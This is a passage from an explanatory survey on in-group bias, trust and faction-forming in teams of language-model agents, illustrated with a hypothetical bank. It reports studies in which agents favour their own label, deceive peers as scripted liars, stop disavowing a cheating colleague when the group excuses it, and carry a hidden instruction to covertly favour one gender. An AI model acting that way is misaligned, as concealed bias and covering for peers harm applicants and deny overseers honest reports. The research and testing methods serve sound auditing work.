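Every persona delivered the same initial answers and arguments, so any difference in trustworthiness is unwarranted. Averaged over three models and two tasks, the most and least trusted personas were 6.7 points apart, and the most and least insistent were 4.7 points apart. Comparing only the extremes of four or five personas exaggerates these gaps, because chance alone would separate them a little. In the persuasion task, however, the gaps were statistically significant for all three models.

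Agents tended to trust male and White personas least. Gemini 1.5 Pro yielded to male persuaders 40.8% of the time, at least 3.8 percentage points less often than to persuaders of any other gender. Agents with male or White personas were also less likely to stick to their own answers on science questions. Gemini agents with a male persona adopted their partner's answer 60.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.3% across all genders, and agents with a White persona did so 66.1% of the time, compared with 60.5% across all races.

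Li and colleagues compare the low trust in these personas to public distrust of elites. The low trust may also come from training that discourages models from dismissing members of disadvantaged groups, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Agents showed these general preferences and also favoured agents with the same persona. White persuaders did better with White agents than with Black ones on all three models. But Black agents persuaded White agents more often than White agents persuaded Black ones, by 24 points on DeepSeek-V3 after five rounds.

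The personas also changed how often groups were right. Li and colleagues gave half of a group the correct answer to a science question and the other half a wrong one, then swapped the personas without changing the answers. When GPT-4o agents reached a consensus, it was correct 10% more often if the agents with Black personas had started with the right answer than if those with White personas had. An operator who gives agents varied personas to get a wider range of views may therefore also influence whose views prevail.

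### Liars and lone dissenters

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments on trust between agents. One is about the danger of trusting everyone, which makes an agent easy to deceive. The other is about the danger of trusting nobody, which leads an agent to ignore the one colleague who has noticed a problem.

In the first, a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the prompt included no warning that any scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

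In the second experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among individual members. A single agent with every fact chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Distrust may not have been the only cause of these failures, because a group also fails if the member with the decisive fact never mentions it.

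Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical would fix the first problem and worsen the second, and that making them more open would do the reverse. This is an inference from the two experiments, as nobody made the same agents more sceptical and measured both results. It is plausible because a liar and a well-informed dissenter can both disagree with every other agent. Agents in the scout task should ignore a peer that contradicts two others, but in the discussion task they may need to follow the peer that disagrees with the rest. Telling agents to discount minority reports would therefore protect the bank from a lying fraud agent but also lead the others to discount an honest one.

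But the trade-off is avoidable, since Mythos 5 did best in both experiments. One way to avoid it is to distinguish reports that contradict other agents from reports that add information those agents couldn't see. If the fraud agent reports an income of $5,000 and two other agents read $4,000 from the same tax return, they disagree about something all three can see. But if the fraud agent reports a second loan that appears only in its own database, the other agents' failure to mention the loan is not evidence that the report is wrong.

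An agent can also use a peer's record to decide how much to trust it. Suppose the fraud agent has been right in nine of its last ten lone objections and the credit agent in two of ten. An agent that is equally sceptical of both will misjudge one of them. Anthropic makes a similar point about people, whose trust depends on reputation and on institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

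### When the agent's own group turns on it

If agents learn whom to trust from what they have seen, mistreatment by their own group should undo the favouritism that shared history creates. Chen tested this by adding five rounds to the logs of agents that had already played ten. In the added rounds, two named members of each agent's own group targeted it while the rest of the group went along.

On all 15 OpenAI models, the agents stopped identifying with their group, and 58% to 100% of them said they would leave. On 12 models, they also gave far fewer points to members who had taken no active part. They typically kept eight or nine out of ten points instead of giving them to the other group. Agents on the smallest models continued giving points to the group they said they wanted to leave.

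This reaction is partly warranted. Agents running on 14 models gave about zero points to an attacker when the alternative was an uninvolved outsider, which the attacker's record justifies. Cutting off everyone else is harder to judge, since the others had neither harmed nor helped the agent. Agents that only watched a member of their group suffer this treatment lost about half as much identification with the group as the victim did.

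Here too, agents did not always act as they said they would. In a version with three groups, Chen let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to leave their group. On 14 models, 92% to 100% of agents did so when their own group had mistreated them. When a rival group had attacked theirs, no GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agent said it would leave, yet all of them gave up the points and left when given the chance. Most of the agents that left after such an attack joined the neutral third group.

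### Apology, restitution and reprimand

Chen then compared ways to repair the damage. In round 16, the attackers apologised, the attackers returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the attackers, or nothing happened. By round 30, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its own group (out of 10) and its stated identification with the group (from −6 to 6) were:

| Repair | Favouritism | Identification |
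|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| Apology | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| Restitution | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Reprimand | 9.3 | 1.6 |

The reprimand restored identification best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and it also restored it on the three Claude models. Chen attributes this to agents conforming to their group's behaviour. An apology or a refund shows only that two members regret what they did, while a reprimand shows that the group as a whole rejects such treatment.

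Individual reputation could explain the same result. The other members had gone along with the attack, and the reprimand is the first time the log shows them siding with the victim. The agent may be rewarding them for that, whereas an apology from the attackers gives it no new reason to trust anyone else. To separate the explanations, a tester could introduce an in-group newcomer after the reprimand. If the agent favours the newcomer too, it has learned something about the group as well as about the members who spoke up.

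A score of 9.3 means the repair worked, but the bias also returned. The agent again gave almost everything to its own side and almost nothing to outsiders, who had played no part in the dispute. On the stronger models, victims still gave their attackers about zero, whatever the repair. If the credit agent had repeatedly blamed the affordability agent for its own mistakes, a public reprimand from Team Blue might get the two departments' files moving again, but it would not help Green's reports. The bank would also need to test belief separately, because these experiments measured points.

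### When one member cheats

One member's misconduct towards others had a much narrower effect than mistreatment of the agent itself. In another set of scripts, an in-group member cheated in a tournament and the others found out. For 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the cheater's share fell to zero, while favouritism towards the rest of the group changed by less than one point. Chen suggests a single act changes an individual's reputation and that agents infer a group's norms only from repeated behaviour.

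The GPT-4 models, the smaller "mini" models and o3 penalized in-group cheaters less, giving them 1 to 4.3 points more than out-group cheaters who had done the same thing. Terra gave nothing to a cheater who kept the prize but 5.6 points to one who shared it with the group, so a peer could regain trust without becoming more honest.

The group's reaction also affected whether agents spoke out. On 14 models, 96% to 100% of agents gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, that share fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. Among the Claude models, even when the group offered no excuse, every Haiku 4.5 agent gave up the point but only 12% of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents did. If the bank relies on its agents to report a colleague that invents figures, it should test whether they still do so after their teammates have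 called the invention harmless.

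## Testing whether visible labels split a team that must agree

Group labels can also keep a team from reaching a decision. Suppose the bank needs four of its five agents to back the same decision on an application. If the three Blue agents support one another and the two Green agents do the same, no decision gets four votes, even if no agent believes anything false. A faction is a cluster of agents who share a visible label and side with one another.

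Del Giudice and colleagues developed a test for factions that anyone can repeat on a system that logs what each agent commits to in each round, such as a vote, and which peers it writes to. The test suits debates better than one-off votes or hand-offs, because it compares what one agent sends with what another does in the next round.

### Two games that require agreement

In both games, every agent casts a vote each round and sends it, with a short message, to two peers of its choice. In the election game, the agents have 20 rounds to choose a leader, who needs at least 75% of the votes. In the removal game, each agent votes to remove a peer, and a peer is removed when about two thirds of the remaining agents name it. The group wins once it has shrunk to the starting size of its smallest model family, so a team with four families of three has to go from 12 agents to 3. It has 20 rounds, or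 30 if it starts with 25 agents. Agents receive no individual reward, and the prompts don't mention forming groups.

Teams of 9, 12 and 25 agents drew on three, four and five model families respectively (from Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). Some teams had families of equal size and others had one larger family. Each set-up ran 50 times. Without labels, agents saw only names such as "agent_3". With true labels, they also saw their own family and everyone else's. With shuffled labels, every agent's family label was false, so a Qwen agent might read that it was a GPT agent. Del Giudice and colleagues then repeated both labelled conditions with colours in place of family names.

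### From a log to a verdict

The test first turns the log into an agreement graph, a network with an arrow from each sender to each recipient. The weight of an arrow is the rate at which the recipient's next vote matches the sender's:

weight from A to B = rounds in which A wrote to B and B's next vote matched A's ÷ rounds in which A wrote to B

Suppose four of the bank's agents elect a spokesperson, who needs three votes. To keep the log short, each agent writes to only one peer per round:

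| Round | Income (Blue) | Credit (Blue) | Fraud (Green) | Rules (Green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Votes income, writes to credit | Votes credit, writes to income | Votes fraud, writes to rules | Votes rules, writes to fraud |
| 2 | Votes income, writes to credit | Votes income, writes to income | Votes fraud, writes to rules | Votes fraud, writes to income |
| 3 | Votes income, writes to fraud | Votes income, writes to income | Votes fraud, writes to credit | Votes fraud, writes to fraud |
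| 4 | Votes income | Votes income | Votes income | Votes fraud |

The income agent wrote to the credit agent twice, and both times the credit agent's next vote matched, so the arrow from income to credit has a weight of 1. The other arrows within teams have weights of 2/3 (credit to income), 1 (fraud to rules) and 0 (rules to fraud), so the average within teams is 0.67. Of the eight possible arrows between teams, income to fraud has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the average is 0.125. The edge density ratio is the first average divided by the second, or about 5.3. A ratio of 1 would mean agents agreed with both teams equally.

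The next step ignores the labels and looks for clusters. A standard program, the Louvain method, adds up the matches between each pair (four for income and credit, two for fraud and rules, one for income and fraud) and groups agents that agree more than chance would predict. Here it puts income with credit and fraud with rules. Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, then measures how well the clusters fit the labels:

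AMI = (observed fit − fit expected by chance) ÷ (perfect fit − fit expected by chance)

The clusters in the example match the teams exactly, so AMI is 1. This match is weak evidence, because four agents can be split into pairs in only three ways, so random labels would match a third of the time. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore ran two significance tests on the density ratio and two on AMI across all 50 games in a set-up, and declared a faction only if all four passed.

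Both measures have to pass because either can be misleading on its own. The density ratio can be above 1 when Blue agents agree with one another slightly more often but everyone still backs the same candidate. AMI can be high because Blue agents write mostly to other Blue agents, which produces more matches among them even if they follow Green messages at the same rate. The density ratio uses rates, which should correct for this.

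The correction is incomplete, though, because a pair that never made contact counts as zero. Five of the eight arrows between teams in the example are zero for this reason, and leaving them out would lower the ratio from 5.3 to 2. The real games have the same problem. In elections with 25 agents and true labels, agents had 24 peers each but sent an average of only about 20 messages that counted, so some agents must have missed peers. A high ratio can therefore mean that agents write mostly to their own group rather than that their group persuades them more easily. A tester should also report the share of messages that stay within each group and the ratio for pairs that did make contact.

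### Factions follow the label

Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family labels and in none of the 12 without labels. These are the AMI values for teams of nine with equal families:

| Labels | Compared with | Election | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True family | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family | True family | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family | Visible label | 0.35 | 0.69 |
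| Shuffled family | True family | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Colour matching true family | Visible colour | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colour | Visible colour | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colour | True family | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The shuffled labels show that the factions don't depend on shared architecture. If Qwen agents clustered because they reasoned alike or recognised one another's style, they would still have clustered when some of them carried a GPT label. Clusters fitted the true families well enough to pass the test in only two of the 12 experiments with shuffled family labels. Both had nine agents in families of four, three and two, so giving every agent a false label forced all the members of one family to share the same false label. The colours also show that factions can form without the reputation of particular developers.

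The agents mostly accepted the false labels. When asked which family they belonged to, they repeated the false label in 78% of answers and named their real family in 11%. In one election, a Qwen agent labelled as GPT argued that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

Del Giudice and colleagues also measured style directly, by computing how predictable each peer's messages were to each model. Messages from a model's own true family were slightly more predictable to it in every condition, including the one without labels, where no factions formed. So similar style alone was not enough to split a team. The probability that a model assigned to casting the same vote as a peer, by contrast, followed the visible label. This second measurement doesn't completely isolate the label's effect, because an agent's prompt also contained the messages it had just received, which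 may have come mostly from its own group.

Architecture may still contribute a little. In all six election set-ups, AMI was higher with true labels than with shuffled ones. Agents with the same true label run on the same model, so they are probably more likely to make the same choice regardless of the labels.

### What the labels cost

With true labels, groups used on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the small pieces of text that models generate), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The effect varied considerably with the game and the size of the team:

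| Game and team size | Success, no labels → true labels | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Removal, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Removal, 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
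| Removal, 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |

The averages seem to cover different sets of games. The figures for rounds and success match the table only if the last row is left out, but the figure for tokens matches only if that row is included. The increase in tokens would be about 63% over the first five rows, and success would fall from 81% to 67% over all six.

The voting rules probably explain some of the extra rounds and tokens. In a team of nine with three equal families, a leader needs seven votes, but two united families have only six. With 12 agents in four families, a leader needs nine votes, which takes all of three families. A bank that decided by simple majority might see no delay, because the three Blue agents could outvote the two Green ones. The harm would then be a one-sided decision, which would not show up in a count of rounds and tokens.

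It is also unclear how much the factions themselves contributed to the delays and lower success. Labels produced the factions and the delays, but they also gave the agents something extra to discuss. Elections with 25 agents had the lowest AMI but the largest drop in success. Comparing labelled games with strong and weak factions at the same team size would help to settle this.

Groups of agents can fail to agree even without labels, so a test of labels needs unlabelled games as a baseline. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of identical Qwen3 agents to settle on one of their members' starting numbers. The agents had no preference about which number won, yet only 41.6% of groups without a saboteur succeeded. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. With the larger of the two Qwen3 models tested, it was 75.4% when the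 prompt didn't mention the possibility of malicious agents and 59.1% when it did. An irrelevant sentence about peers can therefore hinder agreement even if it doesn't divide the agents into groups.

### Did the agents have anything at stake?

These agents lost nothing by supporting a peer with the same label. Factions might be weaker if such support involved a loss, since Chen found smaller label effects when favouritism did.

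But an agent still had some stake in the games. The election prompt said that the leader would speak for the group and relay orders from humans, so an agent had some reason to care who won. In the removal game, an agent that lost the vote stopped taking part. The target size also matched the size of the smallest family, so keeping its own family in was an obvious plan for any agent that could see the labels. This may be one reason AMI was so much higher in the removal game.

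The agents may also have used labels to coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Thomas Schelling's idea that people often solve coordination problems by choosing whatever stands out. An agent that has to find allies among a dozen numbered strangers has little other information, and its own label stands out. But a different label stands out to each family, so this strategy divides the team. A tester could check this explanation by marking one random agent as "first on the list" for everyone to see. If the factions disappear, the agents were probably looking for a way to agree.

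Experiments with real trade-offs suggest that a shared identity can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the players' instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a game in which each received 10 points a round and could put some into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players split it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed. Long and Teplica falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves. This made GPT-4o contribute 2.3 points less per round when both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, but 3.0 points more when both were instructed to maximise their own points. The 3.0-point increase shrank to 0.1 after Long and Teplica reworded the prompt and stopped repeating the rules.

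In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Six of nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and stopped cooperating above that. The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff, since a player who thinks alike would probably cooperate too. An agent could likewise support its own model family because it expects those agents to vote as it does.

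### Questions with a correct answer

When agents are interchangeable, no choice of leader is wrong, so labels might affect an election only because the agents have no other basis for choosing. Del Giudice and colleagues tested this with the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The agents discussed each question while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's. Factions formed again, with an AMI of 0.28 to 0.40 under true labels and at most 0.05 without labels.

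Labelled groups also answered fewer questions correctly. With nine agents, the share of correct answers fell from 81.8% to 75.0%, and with 12 agents it fell from 72.2% to 64.1%. Shuffled labels lowered it slightly further, to 72.0% and 61.9%. A group failed if its leader was wrong or if it elected nobody, so these figures don't separate wrong answers from deadlocks. Labelled groups took 15% to 31% more rounds, which suggests that deadlock contributed to the drop.

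The logs contain examples of both. In one game, an agent kept the correct answer and voted for a peer because the two shared a label, but the group never elected a leader. In another, a Qwen agent that had the correct answer backed a Qwen peer that had a wrong one, then wrote only to Qwen agents and switched to their answer. That peer won with seven of nine votes, and the group got the question wrong.

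These results partly agree with those of Soffer and colleagues, who found that models discount wrong answers from another model family. In their experiments, step-by-step reasoning removed most of the group effects. The agents in the election games also reasoned before voting, sometimes for thousands of words, but still formed factions. The different tasks may explain this, since reasoning can show that an answer is wrong but gives an agent little help in choosing between equally suitable leaders.

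### Larger models and other prompts

The models all had open weights and roughly 20 to 35 billion parameters. No single model family was needed for factions to form, but the strength of the factions depended on the mix of families. When Del Giudice and colleagues removed Gemma from the balanced teams of nine, AMI with true labels fell from 0.53 to 0.27 in elections and from 0.76 to 0.53 in removal games.

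Stronger models might not split, since arbitrary labels had almost no effect on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 in Chen's allocation tests. But Astra did take sides when its history showed others doing so, and Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test a team that mixed Astra with models like Gemma.

The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only how a prompt presented the same persona, and cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents shifted by 75.2 percentage points. In a simulated echo chamber, the same kind of change affected which agents interacted. The agreement graph depends on whom agents write to, so a tester should also try a reworded prompt in this test.

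## Testing whether the group's decision is more biased than its members

Suppose each of the bank's five agents is right about 70% of applications, instead of 80% as in the first example. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If the three Blue agents always vote as a bloc, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. If they vote as a bloc in half of cases, it is right about 76.8% of the time, the average of the two.

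The same unanimous vote is stronger evidence in some of these teams than in others, depending on how many of the judgments behind it are independent. Suppose approval and rejection are equally likely to be correct, and all five agents vote to reject. If they judged independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If the Blue agents all copied one Blue agent, the five votes contain only three separate judgments, and the odds drop to about 13 to 1. If everyone copied the income agent, the odds are 2.3 to 1, the same as for a single vote.

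Agents can also make the same choices without copying each other. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on one programming project, all running the same model, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name.

A tester can check whether agents err independently by counting how often they are all wrong on the same file. Five independent agents that each err on 30% of files would all be wrong on about one file in 400. If all five are wrong on 12 files out of 400, their mistakes are linked, though this may only be because those files are hard. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, makes this kind of comparison using data on 3.4 million job applicants and 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from one vendor. Significantly more applicants failed everywhere they applied than would have if the decisions were independent. In other hiring data,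 without a shared vendor, the same calculation accurately predicted how many applicants failed everywhere, so weak applications alone probably don't explain the excess.

### Voting can magnify a shared lean

Independence makes a team more accurate, but it can also make the team more biased than its members. Suppose that each agent approves 60% of borderline applications from men and 50% of those from women, a gap of 10 points. A majority vote of five independent agents would approve 68% and 50%, a gap of 18 points. With 25 agents, the figures would be 85% and 50%, a gap of 35 points. The gap grows even though no agent influences another, because counting many votes averages out the random variation that partly hid each agent's bias. If all five agents copied one of them, the gap would stay at 10 points.

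So a team can be more biased than its members without any discussion. To find out what discussion adds, the tester needs to collect the agents' separate answers, have ordinary code count them as votes, and compare the result with the interacting team's decision.

### How a group settles on one word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies how interaction changes a preference when neither option is better. In its naming game, a program draws two agents at random, and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The prompt doesn't mention a wider group or ask for general agreement, but the group usually ends up using one word.

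The 11 word pairs included "straight" and "gay", and "White" and "African". An agent's individual bias is its chance of picking a given word before it has any memories. The collective bias is the share of runs in which the whole group settles on that word. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B.

With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent has only 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to pick each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups instead of calling the model for every choice. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

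In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified the preference that agents started with. It also created new preferences. GPT-4o and Llama agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that leaned towards "African". Individual agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but interaction reversed this preference in groups. The direction of a group's preference also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although individual agents on all four models had nearly the same preference.

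Memory can make a group biased even when its members show no bias at first. Suppose an agent initially picks the two words equally often, but after a mismatch it picks "African" 60% of the time. Every mismatch then moves both players a little towards "African", which puts that word into more agents' memories and moves them further. Testing an agent with no history would miss this bias. If agents initially prefer one word but favour the other after a mixed history, the group can reverse its members' initial preference.

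Luck matters less in larger groups. With three agents, a couple of early matches on "White" can fill everyone's memory before the lean has had time to affect the outcome. In a large group, lucky streaks in different parts of the group cancel out. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

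For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation for the share of agents in each memory state:

change in share in state k = −(share in k) + sum over all pairs of states i and j of [(share in i) × (share in j) × (probability that an agent in i moves to k after meeting one in j)]

The first term counts agents that leave the state, and the sum counts those that enter it. If all agents remember only the same single word, the shares stop changing, so agreement on either word is a possible end point. Flint and colleagues checked whether each end point was stable, meaning the group would return to it after a few agents switched words. For most models and word pairs, either only the winning word was stable, or both were and the group's starting position led to the winner. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither was stable, and large groups kept using both.

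Group size can determine which word wins. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" occurred only in groups of six or more, so a pilot with five agents would have led to the wrong prediction for a larger team. Small teams also need more runs. Putting 59.9% two standard errors above an even split takes about 100 runs, while a handful of runs would be enough to detect the same lean in a group of 1,000.

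This game is very different from a loan decision. It has no correct answer, and every agent can meet every other. The models are also old, and the prompt asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would do, to avoid triggering its safety training. In a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices, groups still developed new biases that grew with group size, but Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

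Sampling temperature may also matter. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) directly raised the probability of one answer in groups of agents. At low temperature, a strong enough bias in individual agents led almost the whole group to settle on one option. A test run at a different temperature from the real system could therefore miss a collective bias or find one that the system doesn't have.

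### Early luck in a hiring game

In Flint's game, agents gain by agreeing. Gao and Bai (2025) removed that incentive in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* to test whether sharing honest information is enough to bias a group. In each round, ten managers each chose one of ten groups of candidates to hire from and learned whether the hire succeeded. Managers saw either only their own results or everyone's. Each team consisted entirely of people, GPT-4o agents, or Bayesian programs, which update their estimates of each group by the rules of probability.

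When one group of candidates really was better, sharing helped managers find it. When all groups were equally good, sharing concentrated the hires in a few of them. Gao and Bai measured this by entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of all hires. Entropy is highest, at 3.32, when every group gets a tenth. It is easier to read as a number of groups: 2 raised to the entropy gives the number of equally used groups that would produce the same value. Converted in this way, their results are:

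| Managers | Rounds | Extra reward from sharing, one group best | Groups used without sharing, all equal | Groups used with sharing, all equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

With sharing, the GPT-4o agents made about 80% of their hires from a single group. Early luck is enough to start this. Suppose two managers hire from group 4 in the first round and both hires succeed, while the single hires from most other groups fail. All ten managers see these results and choose group 4 next. Those later hires are a normal mix of successes and failures, but group 4's record still looks better than a single failed hire. The managers don't return to the other groups, so they never learn that those groups are just as good.

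The measure can miss bias in individual managers because it pools the hires of all ten. If each manager working alone had fixed on a different group after a lucky start, the pooled hires would be perfectly even and the entropy would be at its maximum. Language models may well behave like this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to delegate each of 50 consecutive tasks to one of two peers. It typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that was the worse peer. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, describes a study by Princeton and Chicago researchers in which individual models formed biases about four invented ethnic groups from hiring feedback, more readily than people did.

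Part of Gao and Bai's result may therefore come from managers forming one shared bias instead of ten different ones. This is still worse for candidates, because someone whom one manager overlooks has no other manager to turn to if all ten overlook the same group.

The evidence that language-model agents are the most biased is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o played four times as many rounds as the people did and read summaries of each group's record instead of the raw results. People's choices became nearly as concentrated in a quarter as many rounds. The main result is better supported. It held for every kind of manager, and *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the paper, extends it to hiring professionals.

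At the bank, the same process could produce what looks like loyalty to Team Blue. If the first few Blue reports happen to be accurate and all five agents read the same log, they might stop consulting Green. The Green agents' choices can distinguish early luck from in-group favouritism, because favouritism would lead them to prefer Green reports, while early luck would lead them to prefer Blue ones.

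### Credit and income decisions

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes financial decisions less fair. Eight teams predicted whether customers of a German bank were a high credit risk, and 12 predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Each team had three different models, which discussed each case until they all agreed or five rounds had passed. In one format the models worked from a shared discussion throughout, and in the other each model drafted its own answer first.

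One measure of bias was the difference between a team's accuracy for men and its accuracy for women. These are three of the income teams:

| Models in the team | Each model alone | Team, shared discussion | Team, separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
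| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The team in the top row was more biased than any of its members, and the team below it was less biased than any of its members, although the members had similar scores. Across all comparisons between a team and one of its members, bias fell slightly, by a median of 3% on income and 8% on credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, bias rose by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. The difference in precision (how often a positive prediction is correct) grew about tenfold in the worst income cases.

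These extremes partly result from how Madigan and colleagues calculated them. They compared each team with each of its members and divided the difference in bias by the member's own bias. With separate drafts, the team in the bottom row was 24% more biased than Claude Sonnet 4 and 37% less biased than Grok 4, so it counts as both a worsening and an improvement. When a member has almost no bias, even a slightly more biased team shows a large percentage increase. A vote among the members' separate answers would be a fairer baseline.

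Some of the unpredictability is probably also noise. The income test covered 488 people. If half of them were women, changing five answers about women could move the bias by 0.02, which is about how far the top team exceeded its most biased member. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a team's fairness has to be tested on the team itself. That still seems right, because nobody could have used the members' scores to tell the top two teams apart.

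### When several agents have the same instruction

Madigan's teams had whatever biases were already in their models. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a known bias and measured how much of it reached the final decision. The agents had to predict which students would fail a course. A hidden instruction told some agents to give female students "strongly more favorable consideration" in borderline cases and not to mention it. In other runs, the instruction favoured male students.

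Their measure, Favor Bias Strength, compares predictions with and without the instruction:

Favor Bias Strength = (favoured group's predicted failure rate without the instruction − its rate with the instruction) + (other group's rate with the instruction − its rate without)

If the bank's agents predict default instead of failure, an instruction to favour women might lower women's predicted default rate from 30% to 22% and raise men's from 28% to 33%. The score would be 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. The 2-point difference that existed without the instruction does not affect the score. This isolates the effect of the instruction, but a system with a large existing bias can score zero.

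In the full system, an explanation agent summarises patterns in the data and a prediction agent uses the summary to estimate each student's risk. A conventional statistical model makes its own estimate. If the prediction agent and the statistical model agree on pass or fail, the statistical model's answer stands, and if they disagree, a judge agent decides. Wu and colleagues biased each agent separately, then all three together. The table gives the scores for maths students when the instruction favoured women, with the score of a single biased agent working without the rest of the system for comparison:

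| Model | Single agent, no system around it | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

With Gemini 3, the combined effect was nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. With GPT-5.4, it exceeded the sum by less than the margin of error, and with the other three models it was smaller than the sum. Wu and colleagues present the Gemini 3 result as a general pattern, which their own figures don't support.

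The Gemini result also looks less like amplification given how the system works. A biased prediction agent disagrees with the statistical model more often, but an unbiased judge can side with the statistical model. A biased judge has little influence when there are few disagreements to decide, which is why biasing the judge alone produced a score of only 0.008. When both are biased, the prediction agent creates the disagreements and the judge settles them in favour of women. The system therefore suppressed each bias when it occurred alone, but not when the two occurred together. Even then, it was no more biased than a single Gemini agent.

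The Gemini result is also smaller in similar data on a Portuguese course, where the combined effect was 0.140 and the separate effects added up to 0.113. The maths data covered 395 students, and only a fifth of them were in the test. Instructions to favour men affected a single agent more than instructions to favour women did in the Portuguese course, but less in maths. A tester who uses this method should bias the agents separately and together, and in both directions.

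Such a fault could arise at a bank without any malicious instruction. If one department's template adds the same slanted sentence to three agents' prompts, testing one agent at a time would show three small effects but miss how the group decides when all three prompts contain the sentence, as they will in use.

### Facts that only one agent has

A group can also go wrong even when every member judges its own evidence sensibly. Suppose all five of the bank's agents know the same three facts favouring approval, and each also knows a different fact favouring rejection. If all facts have equal weight, each agent has three facts for approval and one for rejection, so it votes to approve. Together, however, the agents have five facts for rejection and only three for approval. Without discussion, they would vote unanimously for the wrong decision, and testing each agent on its own file would reveal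 no error.

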